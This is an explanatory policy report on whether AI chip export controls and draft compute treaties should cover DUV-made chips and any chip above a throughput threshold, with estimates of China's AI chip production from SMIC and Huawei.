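# Extending chip export controls and compute treaties to older lithography equipment and to any chip above a throughput threshold

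## What do chip controls and draft compute treaties cover now?

Governments can limit how much computing power goes into artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the chips that supply it or the machines that make those chips. The United States and several allies already do this through export controls, which are national rules that forbid sending listed goods abroad or require a licence to do so. Researchers have also drafted compute treaties, under which states would limit or monitor the chips and computation they use for AI. No compute treaty is in force as of December 2026.

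Several of these rules and proposals focus on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with light of very short wavelength. The most advanced chips need these machines, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of those in commercial use. Factories can also make AI chips with the previous generation of equipment, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, though with more effort and waste, and Chinese factories are doing so. A rule that covers only EUV machines, or only chips made with them, misses those chips. Governments could extend the rule to older machines, or cover any chip that computes faster than a set limit, regardless of how it was made. Whether either change would add much depends on what the existing rules and drafts already cover, which is hard to judge without a rough idea of how AI chips are made.

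### From design to finished chip

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. That arithmetic is most of the work in training an AI model (adjusting it to fit data) and in running it afterwards. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, put the planned 2026 capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at almost $700 billion, most of it for AI infrastructure. It also said that chip manufacturing increasingly limits how fast that computing power can grow.

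The companies that design AI chips usually don't make them. Nvidia, which designs the large majority, sends its designs to a contract factory, usually one owned by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The factory coats a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects the pattern of one layer onto the coating. The factory washes away the parts that the light has changed, then etches the exposed silicon or lays down new material on it. It repeats this process for dozens of layers, until the wafer carries a grid of finished circuits. Lithography determines how fine the pattern can be, and therefore how many transistors fit into a given area.

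The physics behind the EUV bottleneck fits in one formula. The finest pattern of lines that a machine can print in a single pass has a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of about

k₁ × λ ÷ NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics take in, and k₁ stands for everything else about the process and cannot go below 0.25. The most capable DUV machines use light of 193 nm and print through a thin layer of water, which raises their numerical aperture to 1.35. Their floor is therefore about 36 nm. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm with an aperture of 0.33, for a floor of about 10 nm. A factory with only DUV machines can get below its floor by multipatterning, that is, by printing one layer in several passes with the patterns slightly offset. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a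 chance of misalignment.

Chip factories sell their manufacturing processes under names such as "28 nm" or "7 nm", each marking a generation, or process node. The numbers once tracked a physical dimension on the chip but no longer do. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI's inputs, lists TSMC's 4N process in the same family as N5. A lower number still means a later and denser generation, so the names can be used to rank processes. But a law that sets its limit at 28 nm relies on a manufacturer's label unless the drafters add a physical test.

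After lithography, the factory cuts the wafer into individual dies. The logic die does the arithmetic, but it would sit idle most of the time if data reached it slowly, so most data-centre AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. A separate manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the two. TSMC calls its version CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate).

These inputs differ in how much of their supply goes to AI. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. AI's full share of advanced logic is a bit higher because other companies design AI chips too, but most advanced logic still goes into phones, laptops and other ordinary products. A control on EUV machines therefore affects much of the electronics industry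 as well as AI, while HBM and CoWoS packaging are used almost entirely for AI.

### Counting operations, and counting them per second

The rules on chips all use two units that are easy to confuse. FLOP measures the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, while FLOP/s measures how many a chip can perform each second. One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick, reaches 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would reach 15,840 trillion FLOP/s and complete a training run of 10²² FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or one week.

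A treaty can cap the total, which limits what people do with their chips, or it can draw a line at a rate, which limits the chips that they may hold unwatched. Chip definitions deal in rates. US export law has its own measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which also takes account of how long the numbers are:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Sixteen H100s also have a combined speed of 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, but the figures match only because the number of chips happens to equal the number of bits. The treaty drafts below use the H100 as a unit, the H100-equivalent.

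### Export controls and treaties

An export control is a domestic law, so the target country doesn't have to consent to it and takes on no obligations. It binds only companies under the issuing government's jurisdiction and can withhold only what they sell. For chipmaking equipment, that can be a large share of the market: American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* cites a US government figure of 90 percent for the combined market share of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

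Parties to a treaty accept limits on themselves and let the other parties check that they comply. If China joined one, inspectors could enter Chinese chip factories regardless of which machines the factories used or who had sold them.

Export controls and compute treaties overlap, because treaty drafts usually include export controls against states that don't join. *Keep the Future Human*, for example, proposes that signatories restrict non-signatories' access to high-end hardware. Export controls can also be used to pressure states to agree to a treaty. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves China permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to reach a mutual deal.

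Such a deal is still some way off. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a lay survey of the research dated 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026) reports that the technical tools for checking what data centres are doing aren't ready. David thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites until the tools are ready.

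Export controls, by contrast, have had an effect for years, and those on chipmaking equipment are strongest for EUV machines. *The Lithography Loophole*, a June 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), credits US and allied rules with keeping high-end equipment out of China but faults the Biden administration's 2022 controls for leaving a gap below that level. China has several hundred DUV machines, and its leading chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), uses such machines to make chips for Huawei, its main customer. AEI would regulate chipmaking tools by technical performance, apply a presumption of denial to all of China, whereas current rules depend on who the buyer is, and restrict the servicing of machines already there. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, targets the same gap.

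For finished chips, US law already uses throughput thresholds to control exports. It sets limits on total processing performance (TPP) and on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, and a chip over the limit needs a licence regardless of the type of light used to print it. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes further conditions that the Trump administration added in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. One requires chipmakers to send their chips to an outside laboratory, which confirms that they perform no better than reported.

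### By origin, by performance, by purpose

A rule can cover chips based on how they are made, what they can do, or what they are designed for.

Defining chips by origin means naming a process node or a kind of machine. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes an option of this type, which is to control chips made abroad with controlled equipment or software. The advantage is that officials can apply the test before a chip exists. Advanced factories are few, enormous and hard to hide, and the machines inside them can be counted. The disadvantage is that the test errs in both directions. A rule that covers only chips made with EUV lithography, for example, restricts a phone processor that no one worries about and misses an AI chip made with DUV lithography that many people do worry about.

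Performance is the more direct test. A throughput limit covers fast chips from any factory, and it doesn't go out of date when manufacturing methods change. However, someone has to measure the chips, and designers have a reason to build to just under the limit. A per-chip threshold also doesn't limit what a buyer can do with a thousand chips that each fall below it.

A definition by purpose, such as "designed primarily for AI", comes closest to what the drafters care about, and it exempts consoles and phones. But a chip's purpose can't be determined from its hardware. Today's AI processors descend from graphics chips for video games, and a manufacturer with a reason to call its product something else will do so.

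Drafters can combine the tests, and what the rule covers then depends on whether they join them with "and" or "or". A rule for chips that are made with EUV *and* meant for AI misses every AI chip made with DUV alone. If the rule uses *or* instead, it covers the chips in most of the world's new smartphones.

### The argument for EUV as the bottleneck

In *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* (28 September 2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias presented EUV lithography to a general audience as a possible way to regulate AI. He complained that the usual advice about dangerous AI had been to worry more, without any measure that a government could adopt. He argued that tough rules for American laboratories might just hand the lead to less careful Chinese ones. Cutting China off from Western and Taiwanese chips would hurt but wouldn't settle the matter, since China has its own chip designers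 and factories. But China lacked EUV lithography machines, which all factories for modern chips used. ASML was the only supplier and had spent 17 years and $9 billion developing the technology. A regulator could perhaps supervise this one Dutch firm, even with no hope of supervising the world's AI researchers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a broader form of this reasoning in 2025. The nonprofit expects superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task) to end in human extinction. Its notes on chip production, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, describe a supply chain with fewer suppliers further upstream. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. It makes most AI chips on its 5 nm generation, which probably runs in two or three plants. Two or three companies dominate HBM, and ASML alone makes EUV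 machines. MIRI concludes that such a chain would be fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret.

Both versions work only if AI chips require EUV. That was a fair description of the leading factories in 2022, but it doesn't describe China's well in 2026. According to American Affairs, SMIC has been pushing ASML's DUV machines past their intended capabilities to make Huawei's most advanced designs, including its Ascend AI chips, and the yields (the share of dies that work) are often low and inconsistent. Low yields make chips expensive, but they don't stop a government that is willing to pay. China can also narrow its computing gap with the United States by installing weaker chips in larger numbers, according to CNAS (2025). That takes more electricity, which is less of an obstacle for China because, by CNAS's estimate, it is adding new energy sources ten times faster than the United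 States.

The argument also depends on ASML remaining the only supplier, and the evidence for that is thinner. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* carries a Reuters report that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025 and was testing it. ASML still has a monopoly on EUV machines for commercial production, and a prototype is a long way from a factory full of reliable machines. China may be closer to independence in the older DUV technology. CNAS reports that SMIC is testing an immersion DUV machine, which prints through water, from the Chinese startup Yuliangsheng. If that machine works at volume, a Western ban on selling DUV machines will also lose force, a problem that a treaty binding China itself would avoid.

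### What MIRI's draft agreement covers

The most detailed treaty text so far is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce these limits, members must know where the world's AI chips are, so the draft must define "AI chip". Article II uses all three kinds of definition.

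| Term in Article II | Kind of test | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computer chips | Origin | Any process at least as advanced as 28 nm |
| AI chips | Purpose | Specialised chips "designed primarily for AI computations"; may include other hardware that users can effectively repurpose; details left to an annex |
| Covered chip cluster | Performance | Any set of AI chips, or networked cluster, above 16 H100-equivalents (253,440 TPP) |
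| AI chip manufacturing equipment | Use | Equipment for fabricating, testing, assembling or packaging AI chips; fuller list left to an annex |

The draft's 28 nm threshold is very broad, so on paper its definition of chips has no loophole for those made without EUV. Factories made 28 nm chips on DUV machines for years before EUV entered commercial production, and every DUV-made AI chip that concerns American officials is from a later generation. The definition covers the chips SMIC makes for Huawei, and one of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which has 384 Ascend chips.

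The origin test is too broad by itself, because AI chips are only a subset of what it covers. The purpose test is supposed to pick out that subset, but Scher and colleagues concede in their commentary that no bright line separates AI chips from others. They therefore use a throughput limit. If the chips in a cluster could be configured for training or running AI, and together they exceed the limit, the parties must monitor them. Scher and colleagues prefer operations per second to other measures, including memory, because they think it matters most in training.

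The wording of the cluster definition partly supports this. It applies to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", and it describes a networked cluster as made of "chips", not specifically AI chips. Chips count as networked if they share a location, if the total bandwidth between machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has linked them to work together. The examples include "every supercomputer", and some supercomputers run largely on general-purpose processors. But Article V, which requires states to keep covered clusters in declared and monitored facilities, refers to their contents as "these AI chips". A government with a large cluster of gaming cards could cite that phrase to argue that its cluster is exempt, though better drafting would remove the ambiguity.

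The limit is exactly 16 H100s, so three servers with eight H100s each in one building fall under the rule, while two do not. Scher and colleagues chose this number to spare private individuals while making illegal training runs impractically slow. According to a footnote in *Article II*, the web version of the same definitions from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it is twice the limit that the book treats as clearly safe.

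Article VI covers the making and selling of chips. Its notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest that monitoring start with HBM, logic dies and later steps such as packaging and server assembly, "along with key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". No other machine is named, but the list could still cover some chips made with DUV. "Logic die fabrication" can include SMIC's factories, which use DUV, and most data-centre AI chips need HBM whichever machine printed their logic, so monitoring HBM would catch some chips that monitoring EUV machines would miss. But the starting points are based on "existing bottlenecks", and the bottlenecks described are those of the TSMC supply chain. Inspectors who began by tracking EUV machines would not find SMIC's production that way.

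That matters more than a gap in the definitions would. The draft plainly prohibits hiding a cluster of DUV-made chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. But enforcing that rule requires knowing that the chips exist, which is easiest to learn at the factory.

The definition of manufacturing equipment is also ambiguous. It includes lithography without mentioning a wavelength, so a DUV machine can qualify. But the definition depends on what the equipment is for, and the annex would have to specify whether that test applies to each machine or to a whole model. If it applies to each machine, a DUV scanner in a factory for car chips is outside the rule until its owner switches to AI chips, which makes the rule easy to evade. If it applies to a whole model, the rule covers practically every immersion DUV machine in the world, because even factories with EUV print most of a chip's layers with DUV.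 That would put a large part of the ordinary chip industry under treaty control.

That choice is important because MIRI treats equipment more strictly than chips. Sales of AI chips between parties carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking machines do not, and non-parties may buy neither. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the stricter treatment: chips last only a few years, whereas a factory keeps producing them, and a state could join the treaty, build up a chip industry with imported machines, and then withdraw. The same reasoning applies to machines less advanced than EUV, since a state that left with a few hundred immersion DUV machines would also keep a chip industry, though a more expensive one.

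The website's notes describe current AI chips as easy to distinguish from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Scher and colleagues sound less confident about telling chips apart in their commentary. The two positions are compatible if the notes are read as describing only today's chips. An inspector can now tell an H100 from a phone processor, but it is much harder to write a legal definition that will hold for ten years when chip designers have a financial incentive to get around it. The draft partly allows for this by giving its technical body the power to propose new definitions. The notes also describe a fallback, a ban on all new AI chips, in case monitoring production or preventing smuggling proves infeasible. The ban would depend even more on the distinction, because inspectors would have to confirm that working factories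 were making only other kinds of chips.

Taiwan, home of TSMC and so of most AI chip production, could not easily sign an agreement that has China as a founding member. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement similar to the one Taiwan has for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Without something similar for chips, the draft would not cover the largest producer with EUV equipment, a much bigger gap than SMIC.

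### Plan A

The other widely discussed proposal, *AI 2040*, is a year-by-year story with policy supplements, not a legal text. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published this sequel on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it Plan A because they mean it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while companies in several countries advance slowly and in step. All AI research becomes public, and the great powers accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could wreck the other's chips if the deal collapsed.

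Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* is a good guide to the plan's chip provisions. Its writer contributed parts of *AI 2027* and a little of Plan A, but speaks only for himself. Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. Sales records and the size of big data centres would let them trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips. The governments order the handful of factories that make new chips to sell only to licensed customers, and place auditors on site to check compliance.

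The post gives TSMC's factories in Taiwan, Intel's in the United States and SMIC's in China as examples. SMIC has no EUV machines, so Plan A, as the post describes it, makes control depend on whether a factory can produce AI chips, not on what equipment it has. The post calls this part easy because all these factories are in the United States, in China, or in states that depend on one of them. That seems right as long as both governments want the deal. If both have auditors at the factories, neither has to stop anyone from buying a machine.

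The account is less precise about which chips count. Astral Codex Ten describes AI chips as high-powered devices very different from consumer hardware, and offers price as a practical guide. An H100 costs $40,000, so a cheaper computer can't contain one. Price wouldn't work as a legal test for long, because according to the same post, the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 percent a year. At that rate, H100-level throughput would cost less than $7,000 after five years, which some gaming enthusiasts could afford.

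Plan A addresses consumer hardware in terms of total capacity. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, too many to gather in secret. If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice today's level, governments could cap it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. The plan also sets its overall limits in throughput. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes a US cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for 2032, with total computing power growing by no more than a factor of four a year. An Ascend chip from a DUV line and an Nvidia chip from an EUV line would both count toward that total according to their throughput.

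If China signs, neither MIRI's draft nor Plan A needs EUV to determine which chips the deal covers. Plan A's list includes SMIC only because Beijing agrees to this in the scenario. If Beijing refused to sign, or signed and later withdrew, the other governments would have to go back to withholding equipment, and how much that achieved would depend on how many AI chips China can make with the machines it already has.

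## How much AI computing power can be made without EUV machines?

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, by Epoch AI's median estimate, with the combined throughput of roughly 880,000 Nvidia H100s. SMIC, which uses DUV machines because it has no EUV machines, now makes most of their logic dies. Their combined computing power is less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. How much these chips matter depends on the purpose of the rule. The 4 percent figure is somewhat reassuring if the goal is to keep China well behind the United States, but the chips are already more than sufficient to break a treaty that forbids training runs above a fixed size.

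### How multipatterning works

The lines an immersion DUV machine prints in one pass must be at least about 72 nm apart, centre to centre (a half-pitch of 36 nm). The limit comes from diffraction. Light spreads out as it passes through the mask (the master copy of one layer's pattern), and it spreads wider when the pattern is finer. If the lines are too close together, the lens can't collect enough of the light to rebuild the image, and the wafer receives an even blur. The tightest wiring in a 7 nm process has lines about 40 nm apart, so a factory with only DUV machines has to build it up from coarser patterns.

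One way to make lines 40 nm apart is to divide them between two masks. Each mask carries every second line, so its lines are 80 nm apart, which the machine can print. The factory exposes the first set and etches it into a hard protective layer on the wafer. It then coats the wafer again, exposes the second set shifted sideways by 40 nm, and etches that into the same layer. A final etch transfers all the lines to the material below. The weak point is aligning the two exposures. If the lines and the gaps between them are each 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 4 nm off, one gap shrinks to 16 nm and the next grows to 24 nm. Wires that end up too close together can leak current or short-circuit.

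Self-aligned double patterning avoids much of this error. The factory prints a set of lines 80 nm apart and covers them with a thin film. It etches the film off every flat surface, which leaves a narrow wall on each side of each line, and then removes the original lines. This leaves two walls for each original line, spaced 40 nm apart. Repeating the process on the walls, which is called quadruple patterning, gives lines 20 nm apart. The spacing depends largely on the thickness of the film, which factories control very well. But the method produces only long parallel lines, and circuits need lines that stop and start. Cutting the lines takes further exposures, which must line up with the patterns already on the wafer.

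A modern 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), and with DUV the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. AEI estimates that a Chinese factory spends one and a half to two times as many hours of immersion-machine time on a wafer as TSMC spends with its best EUV machines. Each exposure also requires its own coating, etching, cleaning and measuring. Losses compound across the added steps, so if each of 30 extra steps leaves 99.5 percent of the dies intact, only 86 percent survive all 30. The penalty is much worse at 5 nm, where AEI estimates that SMIC's process is 40 to 50 percent more expensive than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent.

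### The A100 and the models trained on it

Leading factories also relied on DUV before EUV was ready. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the main AI training chip of the early 2020s, on its first 7 nm process, N7, which used only DUV. TSMC introduced EUV in a later variant, N7+.

Meta reported training the largest version of LLaMA, its language model from early 2023, on 2,048 A100s in about 21 days. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis reported the same year that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days, though OpenAI has never confirmed this. If the report is right, the run took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some twenty times the level above which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training outright.

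An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.32 H100-equivalents, so the reported GPT-4 cluster comes to about 7,900 H100-equivalents. Huawei's output for 2026 would be enough for more than a hundred such clusters. This doesn't put China level with American laboratories, because today's frontier models use far more computing power than GPT-4 did. But a treaty covering only chips made with EUV would have left out the chips used for GPT-4, the best-known AI model of 2023.

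### What SMIC makes for Huawei

SMIC began shipping its N+2 process, roughly equivalent to 7 nm, in 2023. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) put the process about five years behind TSMC and predicted that factories making such chips would lose money without state subsidy. SMIC's newer N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's figures, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only about 20 percent denser than N+3.

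TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) confirmed from a teardown that SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor on its N+3 process with DUV machines. TechInsights doubted that the process would suit data-centre chips, because they are much larger and a large die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei seems to have made its dies smaller for the same reason. The new Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, whereas the 2025 Ascend 910C has two of about 665 mm² each. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei plans to make around 750,000 of one version of the 950, the 950PR, on N+3 this year.

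Public yield figures are scarce and poor. Tom's Hardware put the yield of chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, at about 20 percent.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by a factor of three or more. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave what they called a conservative estimate for processes of 7 nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), relaying a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, gives a figure of fewer than 20,000 a month for all of China in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the gap may be the difference between what the installed machines could process and what they actually produce. The estimates are also hard to compare because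 some sources call N+3 a 7 nm process and others call it 5 nm.

### From wafers to H100-equivalents

The following formula converts wafers into computing power:

H100-equivalents per wafer = dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × share surviving packaging × (chip throughput ÷ H100 throughput)

For the Ascend 950, a standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 whole dies of 400 mm². If defects fall at random, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work, which implies a D of 0.26 and a yield of 35 percent at 400 mm². The wafer therefore gives about 50 good dies, or 25 pairs. If 80 percent of the pairs survive packaging, the rate Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, 20 finished chips remain. Each has about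 half the throughput of an H100, so the wafer supplies roughly 10 H100-equivalents. With Cambricon's yield of 20 percent, it would supply 6.

The same calculation works for an older process. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, is a good stand-in for a 14 nm chip because TSMC made it with DUV on a 12 nm process derived from its 16 nm one. The table's figures for the two TSMC chips are based on 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a plausible rate for a mature process. Actual yields are higher than the table implies because manufacturers commonly switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the chip anyway.

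| | H100 (EUV) | Ascend 950 (DUV) | V100 (DUV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | TSMC 4N | SMIC N+3 | TSMC 12 nm |
| Logic dies per chip | 1 × 814 mm² | 2 × 400 mm² | 1 × 815 mm² |
| Whole dies per wafer | 63 | 143 | 63 |
| Yield | 44% | 35% | 44% |
| Finished chips per wafer | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 22 | 10 | 2.8 |

It takes about eight V100s to match one H100. At 300 watts each, they draw 2,400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. To equal the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, a country would need to make about 190,000 wafers of Ascend 950s a month, nearly twice the Chinese target that Nikkei reported. With V100s, it would need 680,000 wafers a month and 55 gigawatts for the chips alone, which is too much for any country to win a race for computing power.

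Chips made without EUV machines could still exceed a fixed compute limit. A cluster of V100s with the throughput of the reported GPT-4 cluster would take about 2,800 wafers and 19 megawatts, which a medium-sized factory and an ordinary data centre could easily supply. MIRI's draft begins to require monitoring at 16 H100-equivalents, which correspond to 127 V100s and could be made from six wafers.

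The arithmetic is also relevant to the dispute over SMIC's capacity. Epoch AI's 2026 mix contains 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 of the larger 910Cs. On the assumptions above, SMIC would need about 11,000 wafers a month to make them all, and fewer if Huawei still has some dies from TSMC. That is less than a fifth of the capacity Patel and colleagues estimated, but more than half of the capacity Nikkei reported.

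If the higher estimate is right, SMIC has ample spare capacity and something other than wafer supply is limiting Huawei. If the lower one is right, wafers are already scarce, because phone processors and other companies' AI chips also need them. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes such a scarcity. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), though that figure includes its many older processes.

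### China's share of the world's AI computing power

Recent estimates use different comparisons. AEI puts China's production capacity at 1 to 2 percent of the whole US-led chip industry's. Epoch AI compares Huawei alone with Nvidia alone and estimates just under 4 percent, with an upper bound of 6 percent. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of Chinese AI chip production, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. China's share of a world total that included Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's would probably be below 4 percent.

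Huawei's output includes chips built with stockpiled foreign parts. According to Patel and colleagues, its 2024 and 2025 output relied on more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for it in violation of export controls, so many of the chips it sold in those years are weak evidence of what SMIC can make. The 2026 total still includes chips with foreign memory stockpiled before the controls. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

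The comparison with Nvidia also depends on the unit. H100-equivalents measure theoretical arithmetic speed. The chips that Huawei could build in 2026 with Chinese HBM come to about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output by that measure, but 1.4 percent when measured by how fast their memory delivers data.

### Can quantity replace quality?

China can make up for weaker chips by installing more of them, as CNAS argues, but each one also needs memory, packaging, electricity and software.

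High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest limit. Patel and colleagues counted 13 million stacks of HBM that Chinese buyers had obtained from abroad, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. China's main memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), has only just begun to make HBM in quantity. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, and predicted that without more foreign HBM Huawei would make fewer than 1 million chips that year.

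Huawei looks set to pass that number comfortably, partly by using the rest of the stockpile and partly by changing the design. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper, slower type of memory found in phones. It delivers data at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, which uses HBM. Huawei aims the 950PR at the first stage of answering a query, when the chip reads the user's text, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The HBM limit therefore still constrains Huawei, but less than it seemed to in 2025, and mostly for work that needs fast memory. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips may contain no HBM for an inspector to count, which would complicate a treaty.

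Older processes make the memory problem worse. It takes eight V100s to replace one H100, and they need at least 128 GB of HBM in total, while the H100 has 80 GB. A country short of HBM would get less computing power from it by spreading it over weak chips.

Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to ease. In its model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But by 2028 each gigabyte in an Nvidia chip supports nine times as much computing power as one in a Huawei chip. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be fourteen to twenty times what it makes now, but still less than a fifth of Nvidia's estimated output for 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic HBM supply in 2028, more than $40 billion worth, would raise Huawei's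 output of computing power to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Electricity is the weakest of the four limits. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala argued in 2024 that China could convert the multi-gigawatt substations of aluminium mills to supply data centres in under six months. If all the computing power Huawei produces in 2026 came from chips as inefficient as the V100, those chips would draw about 2 gigawatts.

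China has a large and experienced packaging industry, and Huawei depends heavily on it. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, and a 20 percent gain in transistor density can provide little of that increase. Most of it has to come from putting more or larger dies into each package, but a single fault can then ruin more silicon.

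Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack logic dies. *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) quotes the Huawei executive Richard Yu presenting it as a way around the lack of EUV. Stacking two dies lowers yield further, because both have to work. At the defect rate used above, half of two-die stacks of phone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of two-die stacks of 800 mm² dies would. Huawei has started with phones, and the first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030.

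Software problems make Huawei's Ascend chips less useful than their specifications suggest. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, but according to Epoch AI it couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. This limit could fade faster than the others, because Chinese laboratories with few alternatives have a strong incentive to fix Huawei's software, and a fix would make every Ascend already installed more useful.

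### Chinese-made lithography machines

All of SMIC's production so far depends on imported machines, and China already has many of them. AEI estimates that about 90 of the immersion DUV machines ASML shipped in 2024 went to Chinese buyers, and that each can make at most 2.4 million passes a year. At around 100 passes per wafer, those 90 machines could print about 2 million 7 nm wafers a year if they ran nonstop and printed nothing else. Actual output is lower because the machines have downtime and many of them print ordinary chips. But even the higher estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity is only 720,000 wafers a year, so the number of lithography machines is probably not what limits Huawei now.

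China has also begun to build its own immersion DUV machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and another Chinese lithography firm. Shanghai Aishengna plans to make about five of the machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

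Twenty machines would hardly matter to the electronics industry, but they could matter more for AI because AI chips need few wafers. If the 20 machines ran as fast and as reliably as ASML's, they could print up to 480,000 7 nm wafers a year, two thirds of the higher estimate for SMIC in 2026. They won't match ASML's machines, at least at first. Reuters' source said that they need more testing and remain far from ASML's standard.

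They may not be fully Chinese either. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, production can't grow much until China finds another source of lenses or learns to make them.

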